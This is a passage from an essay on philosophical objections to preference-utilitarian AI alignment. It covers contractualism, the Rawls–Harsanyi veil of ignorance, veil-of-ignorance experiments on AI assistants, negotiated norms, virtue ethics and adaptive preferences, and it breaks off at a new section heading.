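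His argument is strongest against machines whose aims all come from a deontological theory. A machine that satisfied human preferences within a few firm limits would have little reason to end humanity, since almost everyone wants humanity to survive. The limits would protect Alice and the organ donor. This combination seems more promising than either approach alone, but it departs from Russell's first principle, because satisfying preferences would no longer be the machine's only objective.

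D'Alessandro also warns that adding absolute prohibitions to a machine is harder than it sounds, because almost everything it does carries some risk. A self-driving car forbidden to take any risk of killing a pedestrian could not drive at all. If its designers allowed a risk of one in a million per trip, a fleet making 10 million trips a day at that limit would kill about 10 people a day. The limit also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. A machine that must choose between causing 1,000 deaths and causing human extinction needs a way to rank one as worse.

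## Contractualist objections from what can be justified to each person

An AI can respect every limit a deontologist would set and still have to decide whom to help first. Contractualists object to using preference utilitarianism even for those decisions. They think a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, and they doubt that small gains to many people can justify a severe loss to anyone.

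### The separateness of persons

Nozick's argument about sacrifice drew on an earlier one by Rawls. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* explains that Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), accused utilitarians of distributing benefits among people by the same principles one person would use to distribute them across the stages of a single life. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as their own and balances them as one person would. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (p. 27).

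Nozick used this idea to defend side constraints, while Rawls used it to question whether anyone should add up different people's gains and losses at all. The impartial spectator was a thought experiment, but Russell's machine could actually fill that role, since it would model each person's preferences and choose one course of action for everybody.

A utilitarian can agree that Alice and Bob are different people and that a gain to Alice does not compensate Bob for his loss, but still think that a large enough gain is a good reason to impose the loss. This position is coherent, so the objection needs a case in which it seems wrong.

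### The television transmitter

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes such a case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998, p. 235). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Heavy equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match has an hour left. His injury will not get worse while he waits. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

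Suppose Jones loses 1,000 units of utility by waiting, and each viewer would lose 1 if the match were interrupted. A machine that adds up utilities will leave Jones where he is if there are more than 1,000 viewers. Scanlon instead compares people's complaints one at a time. Jones can complain of an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain only of missing part of a match. The viewers cannot pool their complaints, because none of them suffers the combined loss.

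Excluding malicious preferences gives the victim in the arena some protection, but it does not help Jones, because the viewers bear him no ill will and would enjoy the match just as much if he were safe at home. Dworkin's rule against external preferences does not help either, since wanting to watch football is a personal preference. A side constraint against killing or injuring people would not protect him, because his colleagues would only be failing to help. The remaining objection is to adding up different people's preferences at all, so Scanlon's case is a more basic challenge to preference utilitarianism than the arena.

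Russell's machine would count any viewer's wish to stop the match for Jones's sake. The economist Manski (2025) similarly argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that a utilitarian sum can include people's own views about equity. But Jones's rescue would then depend on how many people cared, as in the arena.

This problem will arise often for machines that serve very large numbers of people. Saving one second for each of a billion people adds up to about 32 years. A machine that added up such savings could accept a terrible outcome for one person to spare everyone else a delay they wouldn't notice.

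### When numbers seem to count

Refusing to add complaints together has unattractive results too. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, all six have equally strong complaints, and comparing them one at a time gives no reason to save the five. Scanlon answers that numbers can break ties, because otherwise the extra swimmers would make no difference to what the rescuers did. But if the lone swimmer would lose 1,000 units and each of the others 990, the lone swimmer has the strongest complaint and there is no tie to break, yet almost everyone would still save the five.

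Some contractualists therefore let complaints add up when they are close in strength. This gives the right answer about the swimmers and still protects Jones from the viewers. But suppose it is always better to relieve five people than one if each of the five suffers half as much. Starting from Jones, ten such steps lead to nearly 10 million people who each lose slightly less than 1. If every step is an improvement, it seems that the match should go on. Anyone who accepts each step and still puts Jones first has a circular ranking, like the pizza preferences in *Human Compatible*, and a machine cannot maximize a circular ranking.

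Risk is a further difficulty. Scanlon notes that people accept construction projects in which some workers will probably be hurt, even though each person who uses the result benefits only a little. He explains this by arguing that what matters is whether the builders took reasonable care. Another explanation is that people judge such projects by everyone's prospects beforehand. If 10 million people each had an equal chance of being Jones, a policy of never interrupting matches would give each of them an expected loss of 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0001 and spare each viewer a loss of 1, so they would all agree to it.

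This would give the utilitarian answer on contractualist grounds. But the viewers never had any chance of being in the transmitter room, so the odds are equal only for people who don't yet know who they are.

### Two veils of ignorance

Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose from such a position, which Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Behind Rawls's veil, people do not know their wealth, talents, social position or moral beliefs. Both men wanted to prevent anyone from tailoring principles to their own advantage, but they reached opposite conclusions:

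| | Harsanyi | Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being each person | Equal | Unknown |
| What people compare | Utilities | Shares of primary goods |
| How they choose | Highest expected utility | Best position for the worst off |
| Plan A (10 and 1) or plan B (5 and 5) | A, by 5.5 to 5 | B, by 5 to 1 |

The last row treats the same numbers as utilities for Harsanyi and as shares of primary goods for Rawls.

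Rawls thought it made sense to plan for the worst under three conditions: people cannot estimate the odds, they would be fairly content with what the cautious choice guarantees, and the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. He argued that all three hold behind his veil because people are choosing the terms of their whole lives and cannot choose again. They must also expect to keep the agreement once they learn who they are, which would be hard for someone who turned out to be Bob under plan A.

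In a 1975 reply, Harsanyi pointed out that nobody lives by such a rule. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane there might crash. The rule can also impose large losses on everyone else. Suppose one policy gives 999 people 10 each and one person 1, while another gives all of them 1.1. Protecting the worst off means choosing the second policy, which leaves 999 people worse off by 8.9 each so that one person can gain 0.1. Rawls thought real institutions seldom present such choices, and he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for every decision within it.

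The weak point in Harsanyi's argument is the assumption that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone. Not knowing who one will be does not make every possibility equally likely. Harsanyi could reply that equal odds are impartial because they give everyone's life the same weight. But a person who objects to adding up lives will also object to treating them as possible outcomes of one lottery. Harsanyi and Rawls therefore each settle much of the argument by how they describe the veil.

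The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between them. She also starts from behind a veil, but according to *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, she arrives at a form of utilitarianism that uses a weighted sum, in which each person's weight depends on how well off they are compared with others. If the worse-off person has a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4, plan A is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25, and plan B wins with 5. Plan A wins only if the better-off person's weight is above 4/9.

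### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested these predictions on 2,508 people in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023). Each participant joined three bots in a group that harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. Some positions in the group offered a much larger harvest than others. Participants chose whether the assistant would follow a principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the best positions. Some participants chose before learning their own position, and a control group chose afterward.

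| Study | Participants | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, veil compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written description of the task | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2. Larger version of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 times |
| 3. Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 times |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 times |
| 5. "Principle A" and "Principle B" as labels | 235 | No significant difference |

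If half of the control group had chosen to help the worst off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 percent did so behind the veil. The veil moved people in Rawls's direction, but this does not show that they would protect the worst off however much others lose, as his rule requires. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with neutral labels, and the effect was too small to detect. Words such as "disadvantaged" may therefore have prompted some of the concern for the worst off in the other studies.

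The researchers then gave people new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that principle when it went against their interests, compared with 30 percent of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest, 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the control group kept their principle when it stopped benefiting them.

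Participants' reasons fit neither Harsanyi's theory nor Rawls's very well. Both describe people who look after themselves under uncertainty, so attitudes to risk should explain much of what they choose. In the first study, these attitudes explained 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while unprompted mentions of fairness explained 51.2 percent. This seems closer to Scanlon's view that people are moved by a wish to justify themselves to others. *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers telling PsyPost that they studied only one harvesting task and that other uses of AI might give different results.

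Utilitarians can also point to experiments in which people did not follow Rawls. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Frohlich and others in which people preferred to set a minimum for everyone and maximize the total above it. A minimum of 3 would rule out plan A but not require a society to give up nearly everything to move one person from 3 to 3.1.

### The sum against the product

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared adding the benefits to each group with multiplying them. They describe the second method, the product rule, as contractualist because it comes from bargaining theory. They asked people in the United States to help a health department choose among three proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by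 $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

When the product and sum rules disagreed, 116 of 216 responses matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and 63 matched neither. Other participants also saw charts of the proposals, and 145 to 165 of their 216 responses matched the product, compared with 24 to 38 for the sum. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. Without them, only 56 of 132 responses matched both rules when the rules agreed, not much better than guessing among three options. Participants also preferred the product to the worst-off rule.

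This is good evidence that people dislike very uneven compromises, but weaker evidence against utilitarianism. Participants were asked for the "best compromise", and a utilitarian might agree that the equal proposal is the best compromise without thinking it is the best policy. The numbers were also in dollars, days, minutes and years rather than utilities. Moore and colleagues note that maximizing a product is equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, as Bernoulli proposed, then someone who adds up utilities could make exactly the same choices as these participants.

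The product rule is also far from Scanlon's view, because it still lets many small losses outweigh a large one. Suppose the highest possible utility for each person in the transmitter case is 1,001. Waiting leaves Jones with 1, and interrupting the match leaves each viewer with 1,000. It takes more than 1,000 viewers to outweigh Jones under the sum and about 6,900 under the product, both far fewer than a World Cup audience.

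The two rules will often lead a machine to the same choice. They led to different choices in about 17 percent of randomly generated scenarios and in 0.7 percent of cases in data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom self-driving cars should save. Even at the lower rate, a system that makes millions of decisions a day would face many cases where the rules lead to different choices.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

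Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed contractualist alternatives to satisfying preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if designers found the true theory, they could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone, and powerful machines that followed it would impose one group's values on the rest.

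One place to look is what people already agree on. Many people support human rights, some because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support, those against violence, leave most choices open, and rights to goods such as health care have less support. Gabriel also discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the documents differed on what the principles meant, and companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organization had.

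He also considers the veil of ignorance. People who did not know their place in society would probably want AI to be safe, to avoid actions that benefit nobody, and to leave room for human control. More tentatively, he suggests that they might require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. By that standard, a machine that greatly helped a billion prosperous users but did nothing for the poor would not be aligned with human values, even if it maximized total preference satisfaction.

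Gabriel is less hopeful about adding up people's views, partly because maximizing does not account for how benefits are distributed. As a utilitarian could point out, his alternative is not neutral either, since it starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. But that is much less controversial than the claim that satisfied preferences are all that matter.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, extend the argument to the popular idea that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They object that this idea gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and does not take seriously the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to draft an eviction notice. Helping the landlord harms the tenant, and the three criteria do not determine which matters more. Comparing total preference satisfaction would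 settle the question, but telling the tenant that eviction satisfies more preferences overall would not give her a reason she has to accept. Gabriel and Keeling want the principles for AI to come from fair processes, so that she could at least see that her claim was treated fairly.

Such processes hardly exist yet. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on written principles all fail to make an AI's answers legitimate where people reasonably disagree about morality.

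It is also unclear which machines Rawls's own principles would cover. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a dispute over whether the basic institutions he had in mind include private companies or only bodies with legal power to coerce. Either way, the principles would cover a system that allocates welfare payments. They probably would not cover a robot that cooks dinner, and few people would want such a robot to serve the worst-off person in the world first.

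### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a single standard for all machines. They describe the usual approach to alignment as a cluster of four claims:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as much as possible, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
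3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as much as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Russell accepts most of these claims, though he makes some allowance for human irrationality in the first. The dispute about preference utilitarianism is mainly about the fourth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead favor negotiated norms, under which, for example, self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road and personal assistants would help their users without harming anyone else.

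Norms negotiated to be justifiable to each person could protect a minority whose preferences would be outweighed in a sum. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, building one might satisfy more preferences overall. Negotiators could instead give copyright holders a veto, because the holders could reasonably reject a policy that ignored their claims.

Roles also offer a better answer to Russell's Somalia problem than giving extra weight to the owner's preferences. Robbie makes Harriet's dinner because that is an assistant's job, but the norms for assistants forbid him to cut in line for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that companies have little reason to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, but good reason to accept norms that benefit them along with everyone else.

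The difficulty is what to do when negotiators fail to agree. If they vote, they are adding up preferences again. If every change requires unanimous consent, anyone who likes the present situation can block it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that when machines hardly affect outsiders, each group can use its own machines. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible for minimum safety standards but much less so for climate policy, where failing to agree means continuing to emit greenhouse gases, which also affects everyone.

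Bargaining also favors people with something to offer. The poor have less to offer than technology companies, and future generations cannot take part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want more than mutual benefit. They think designers should justify a system's goals to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. But then somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, and Russell did not want AI researchers making that kind of judgment.

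### Machines that imagine a bargain

Because real negotiations are slow, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that machines estimate what people would agree to. A machine could follow an existing rule in ordinary cases, imagine a negotiation among the people affected in unusual ones, and ask them directly when the stakes are high. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. A machine that understood the ban as a shortcut to what neighbors would agree on could allow the party. This resembles Hare's use of everyday rules, except that the rules approximate an ideal agreement instead of the greatest total preference satisfaction.

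In the mathematical version, each person's gain, Δuᵢ, is the difference between their utility under an arrangement and their utility without cooperation. The ideal arrangement has the highest product of gains. A machine that cannot find it directly picks the method m with the highest expected value of

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ) − C(m)

where C(m) is the cost of using the method. Suppose following a rule gives an expected product of 20 at a cost of 1, while imagining a negotiation gives 25 at a cost of 8. The rule wins, 19 to 17. But if the machine doubles all of Alice's utilities, which leaves her preferences unchanged, the negotiation wins, 42 to 39. Unlike the plain product rule, this formula therefore needs a common unit, because it subtracts a cost from the product.

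Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models to reason in different ways about 240 cases that AI agents might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file without permission. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Prompting the models to consider only rules took little computation but gave poor results on these hard cases. Prompting them to imagine a negotiation almost always gave the right answer but took the most computation, and prompting them to choose between the two methods first fell in between. The savings in computation are more informative than the accuracy of imagined negotiation, which is unsurprising because the researchers had defined the right answer to the hard cases as the one such a negotiation would reach.

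An imagined agreement also lacks some of the force of a real one. Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone. The owner of the protected file may feel that the decision was hers to make, even if the machine correctly predicted that she would say yes. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, a comment on the proposal by Gabriel and Franklin, suggests centering it on impartial deliberation instead, which would bring it closer to Rawls and Scanlon than to bargaining.

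### What would be left of "maximize"

Russell could adopt some of these ideas without changing his principles, which leave the aggregation rule open. A machine that used the product rule or the worst-off rule would still, in a sense, maximize the realization of human preferences. A machine could also maximize the sum after ruling out any plan that leaves someone below a minimum.

Scanlon's view is harder to fit in. Suppose a machine measures each person's complaint against a plan by how much better that person would do under the plan that suits them best. It then chooses the plan whose largest complaint is smallest. Under plan A, Bob's complaint is 5 − 1 = 4, and under plan B, Alice's is 10 − 5 = 5, so the machine chooses plan A. Now add a plan D that gives Alice 0 and Bob 12:

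| Plans available | Largest complaint under A | Under B | Under D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 5 | – | A |
| A, B and D | 11 | 7 | 10 | B |

Adding a plan that the machine rejects changes its choice from A to B. The machine minimizes something in each case, but it has no fixed ranking of outcomes to maximize. Scanlon would not reduce complaints to a formula like this one. He thinks it can matter how badly off a person already is, so Bob might reasonably reject plan A even though Alice would lose more under plan B.

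Negotiated norms would change Russell's first principle. As with side constraints, satisfying preferences would no longer be the machine's only objective. Robbie could do as much as possible for Harriet, but only within limits that other people had agreed to. The second and third principles could stay almost as they are, since a machine can be uncertain about what people would accept and learn about it from their behavior.

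## Virtue-based objections from character and human flourishing

A machine with only one person to serve would avoid most objections about rights and fairness, because nobody else's claims would compete with that person's. Philosophers who follow Aristotle would still object to it, because they think that living well consists of doing worthwhile things well, and that people can get everything they prefer without living well.

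In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) defend a modern version of this view. They argue that humans are social animals who reason and communicate, and that they flourish by freely using these capacities together. On this view, courage and justice are part of a flourishing life as well as useful to others. They discard Aristotle's defense of slavery, his views on women and his tendency to rank contemplation above everything else.

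On this account, friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure are good for people, which gives them reason to want these things. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy reverses the order, so friendship is good for Harriet because she prefers a life with friends. The two views usually lead to the same recommendations, because most people want friends. They differ when people want too little, or when having a result is different from achieving it oneself.

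### Help on the mountain

Tasioulas illustrates the second difference with a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. He objects that if well-being is an end state, such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, people could in principle reach it passively (p. 238). He thinks well-being consists mainly of succeeding at valuable activities.

Like Nozick's experience machine, the drug is a better objection to maximizing pleasure than to satisfying preferences in Russell's wide sense. If Harriet prefers to climb Everest herself, Russell's robot would train her rather than carry her. But in a note on unaided achievement in *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that the machine might still help if she could never detect it, though he adds that people may have preferences about undetectable help too (p. 314).

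Suppose the robot secretly steadies Harriet's rope whenever she slips, and she reaches the summit believing she did it alone. If she wanted no help of any kind, the robot has frustrated her preference. If she never considered secret help, she may have no preference about it, and the robot may go ahead. An Aristotelian would say she missed part of the achievement either way.

Now suppose Harriet only wants a photograph at the top and is happy to be carried there. Russell's robot would carry her. An Aristotelian might think the climb would do her more good, but few people would want a robot that refused to carry her in order to improve her character. Preference autonomy seems right about this case. Ober and Tasioulas could probably agree, because they consider free choice important to developing virtue.

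The disagreement becomes more serious when machines do nearly everything. Russell worries that people will stop learning what machines already know and become passengers on an endless cruise (p. 255). He expects well-designed machines to urge people to stay in charge, but "myopic, lazy humans" may overrule them. Each person has little reason to spend years studying, even though everyone is worse off if nobody does.

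A preference utilitarian can explain part of this worry. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, studying lowers a person's own utility by 5 units, and each person who studies adds 0.01 to everyone's utility by helping to keep civilization under human control. If only one person studies, that person loses 4.99 units overall, but if all 1,000 study, each gains 10 and loses 5. This argument works only if people care about human competence. Russell also wants a cultural movement to reshape preferences toward autonomy and ability, and away from self-indulgence (pp. 255–256). This proposal seems to assume that some preferences are better than others.

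### Plural values, procedures and participation

Tasioulas's alternative, which he calls a humanistic ethics, begins with the claim that there are many values and no master value. Achievement, understanding, friendship and play belong to well-being, while morality includes justice, charity and the common good. Even human rights cannot cover all of morality, since nobody has a right to mercy. He adds that these values may have no common measure (p. 236).

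Tasioulas gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat such decisions mainly as predictions of whether the accused will flee or commit another crime. Tasioulas thinks the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependents matter too. Two judges could weigh these factors differently without either making a mistake, so an algorithm that made all judges agree would not necessarily improve their decisions.

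Procedures matter as well as outcomes. A cancer patient mostly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine provides it. But Tasioulas thinks criminal sentencing would lose something important with a robot judge, even a less biased one, because the robot could not be accountable as a human judge is and citizens would lose the reciprocity of judging one another (pp. 237–238). This loss seems real, but a defendant who would get five years from a prejudiced judge and three from a fair machine might reasonably accept it. Tasioulas expects no general rule for balancing consistency against human judgment.

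The third element is participation. If machines eliminate many jobs, a basic income can replace the wages but not the chance to do something well with other people. Tasioulas therefore wants AI to improve work wherever possible rather than replace it. He also values democracy partly because participating affirms people's status as free and equal citizens.

Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51 percent of Europeans favored replacing at least some members of parliament with AI (p. 239). A machine that realizes preferences would have to count this as a reason to replace them. Tasioulas sees it as a sign of disillusionment with democracy, and on his view a majority could vote away something valuable without knowing it. But respect for self-government also gives him a reason to respect that vote, which is a difficulty for his view.

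### A choice between two careers

Tasioulas suggests that teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but that there need not be one best profession for each person. There may be several good options, none worse than the others. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have defended this kind of claim with the small-improvement argument. Suppose Alice is choosing between teaching and surgery:

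1. After careful thought, she considers neither career better than the other.
2. The school offers her an extra $500 a year, which makes teaching slightly better than before.
3. She still does not consider teaching better than surgery.

If the careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made teaching better. So neither career is better, and they are not equal. No pair of utilities can represent this, because if U(teaching) = U(surgery), any increase in U(teaching) breaks the tie.

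One explanation is that the careers offer different goods, which can reasonably be weighed in more than one way. Suppose teaching scores 8 for personal relationships and 4 for technical mastery, surgery scores 3 and 9, and a job Alice would find dull scores 3 for both. Relationships could reasonably receive 40 to 60 percent of the weight, and the raise adds 0.2 to teaching.

| Career | Relationships weighted 40 percent | Relationships weighted 60 percent |
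|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Teaching with the raise | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Surgery | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Dull job | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The dull job is clearly a mistake, but the raise does not settle the choice between the other two. A raise worth more than 1 would settle it, because teaching would then be the better choice under every reasonable weighting.

Russell explains hesitation over careers differently. A school leaver who cannot choose between librarian and coal miner may not know how much she would mind coal dust, how to make the best of either career, or whether the local mine will survive (*Human Compatible*, pp. 236–237). He thinks watching the two movies of her possible future lives would usually give her a clear preference.

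This is probably true of most real career choices. But the small-improvement argument can apply even after Alice has watched the movies of both lives. Suppose she finds neither life preferable, and one then gains a slightly nicer kitchen. If she still cannot choose, a lack of information does not explain why. A machine that recorded her first answer as a tie would wrongly predict that she would now choose the life with the nicer kitchen.

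Critics point out that people can make bad trades when they don't rank their options. Alice might give up teaching with a raise for surgery, then give up surgery for teaching without the raise. Neither swap seems wrong to her, but she ends up worse off than she began. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, and a machine acting for her could follow the same rule.

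A machine could therefore serve someone whose preferences have gaps, though it could not always find a single best option. Tasioulas sees a reason to leave such choices to people, because they express and develop their characters by making them (p. 237). Russell's machine would also ask Alice, because her answer might reveal what she prefers. If she has no preference to reveal, the machine learns nothing by asking, but she still has a reason to want to make the decision herself.

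### When people learn to want less

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection to challenge utilitarianism. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him frustrates none of his preferences. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster called such preferences adaptive and distinguished them from desires that people deliberately train themselves to have.

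Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what seems impossible. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine. Almost half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government program told them about it.

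Such adaptation would distort the total if a machine added up people's current preferences. Suppose a college has one free place, which is worth 6 to Bob and only 1 to Alice, whose community has never educated girls. With a fairer upbringing, she would have valued it at 10. The machine would give the place to Bob and record almost no loss to Alice, because the upbringing that deprived her of schooling also lowered the value she places on it.

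Russell's definition of preferences helps somewhat. The two movies can show Alice lives that her community does not allow, so the machine need not assume she prefers staying at home just because she stays there. If she wrongly believes that studying would make her ill, she will see in the movies that it doesn't. But Russell says her answer depends on "who you are now" (*Human Compatible*, p. 237). If Alice has learned that education is improper for women, she might watch herself as a happy graduate and still disapprove of that life.

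Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum listed specific capabilities, including bodily health and practical reason, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. A machine guided by capabilities would try to make it possible for Alice to attend the college even if she did not currently want to, and would leave her free to stay at home.

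That seems better than either ignoring her situation or forcing her to study. Still, outsiders can easily misjudge adaptation. A woman may stay at home because the road to college is dangerous, while wanting both an education and a safer road. A machine that dismissed her choice as the product of oppression would overlook a sensible decision based on better information about the road than it has.

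### Changing preferences without steering them

Russell accepts that a useful robot will change people's preferences, because every experience can change them (*Human Compatible*, pp. 241–243). He distinguishes learning about one's preferences from changing them. Someone who tries durian and finds that she likes it has learned about her preferences, while a drug that made her like durian would have changed them.

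A machine that must satisfy preferences has a dangerous incentive to change them, because it may be easier to make Alice content with staying home than to get her into college. Russell sees the same incentive behind manipulative social media algorithms. It is also unclear whether the machine should satisfy the preferences she had before a change or the ones she has after it. Doctors face this question when patients change their minds about treatment after becoming seriously ill.

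As one solution, Russell considers having machines learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about how their preferences may change. Someone might welcome whatever changes come from traveling, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone in thought. He calls these processes "preference-neutral" because people do not expect them to push their preferences in any particular direction, though he recognizes that some will strongly disagree (p. 243).

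As he says, neutrality is not enough. People who hit themselves on the head do not know how their preferences will change either, but few expect them to improve. Travel seems to differ from a head injury because it lets people compare ways of life and find reasons to change their minds. That distinction relies on an ideal of how a person should form preferences.

Travel may not be neutral, either. Russell suggests that every high-school student could live for a few months in at least two other cultures (p. 245). Parents in a strict religious community might confidently predict that this would weaken their children's faith.

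Letting each person decide which processes are acceptable would avoid imposing Russell's examples on anyone. But meta-preferences can also be adaptive. If Alice has learned that a good daughter does not question her upbringing, she may reject any experience that could change her mind. A machine that respects this preference does nothing to change her views, but encouraging her to question them would mean acting on an ideal of independent thought.

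This ideal is much less demanding than Aristotle's account of flourishing. It requires Alice to know her alternatives and be able to think about them, but it does not specify whether she should choose a convent or a college. Harsanyi's test for true preferences already relies on something similar. Russell could accept the ideal as part of learning what people prefer, but it would still be a view about what is good for people that does not come entirely from their current preferences.

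On page 245, Russell considers using social and educational reforms to make people more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious. He quotes Aristotle's view that the main concern of politics is to give citizens a certain character, then advises "extreme caution". A utilitarian could defend these reforms on the grounds that kinder people's preferences are easier to satisfy together. But the same reasoning could justify teaching poor people to be content with very little. To accept the reforms and reject that teaching, Russell needs some view of what is worth wanting.

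### Recording why people care

A preference ranking shows what someone wants but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who puts work before relationships, who may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure. The ranking is the same in either case. Economists have tried to filter out choices that result from addiction or bias. But deciding which conditions distort a choice, or how much information is enough, requires a judgment that is not contained in the preferences themselves.

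Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which restrict what a machine may count as a value and record how values support one another. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without dictating what they say. A model might require that people still endorse a value after reflection, or that a new value correct an error or omission in an old one.

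In one proposed method, a language model interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Asked directly, people might give slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The model instead asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, and they may mention kindness or support. The method leaves out criteria that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.

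This approach is a promising way to find agreement beneath political slogans. It is not quite neutral, because someone who values wealth for its own sake could object to the grammar. It also would not settle what to do when people have explained their values well but still disagree about abortion. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that most work on thick models is still theoretical.

Most alignment research has used much simpler ideas of value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers published from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 percent did not define values. It also found that 82 percent used preferences in place of values, 87 percent used utility maximization, and only 3 percent described values in detail within a social context.

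The sample probably exaggerates how dominant preferences are in the field, because Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations from four influential works. Several of those works are about training models with human feedback, which normally relies on preferences. Their annotators also agreed only 53 percent of the time on whether a description of values was thin or thick, compared with 84 percent on utility maximization. But using a reward function in training does not commit a researcher to preference utilitarianism, just as a doctor who measures pain need not think that pain is the only bad thing.

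### Virtuous machines or good tools

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) want engineers to give machines something like virtue or moral character. They argue that utility functions and preferences have no ethical significance in themselves, and that human-level AI will be reliably safe and beneficial only if it embodies virtue. Russell, by contrast, would value a machine's virtue only for its consequences.

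Part of the case for virtue is that rules fail in situations that rule-makers did not foresee. Ober and Tasioulas credit Aristotle with this point and argue that practical wisdom, the ability to judge what matters in a particular case, cannot be reduced to rules. They also criticize Russell for treating intelligence as skill in finding means to given ends. Aristotle called that skill cleverness and thought that a wise person must also judge the ends. But Russell's concern is that a machine could be extremely clever without being wise, and calling its skill cleverness instead of intelligence does not reduce that danger.

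Ober and Tasioulas think human morality depends on human nature, which machines do not share. So they want AI to be an intelligent tool that helps people exercise their own judgment, and do not conclude that machines should become virtuous. Wallach and Vallor might approve of a virtuous robot judge, but Ober and Tasioulas propose a qualified right to a human decision. An Aristotelian can therefore agree with Russell that machines should serve people but disagree about what serving them well involves.

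They also call it a fantasy that anyone could survey all the available options, calculate the best one and impartially carry it out. This objection is stronger against utilitarianism as a guide for people than for machines, which can calculate much more.

### What developers ask of their models

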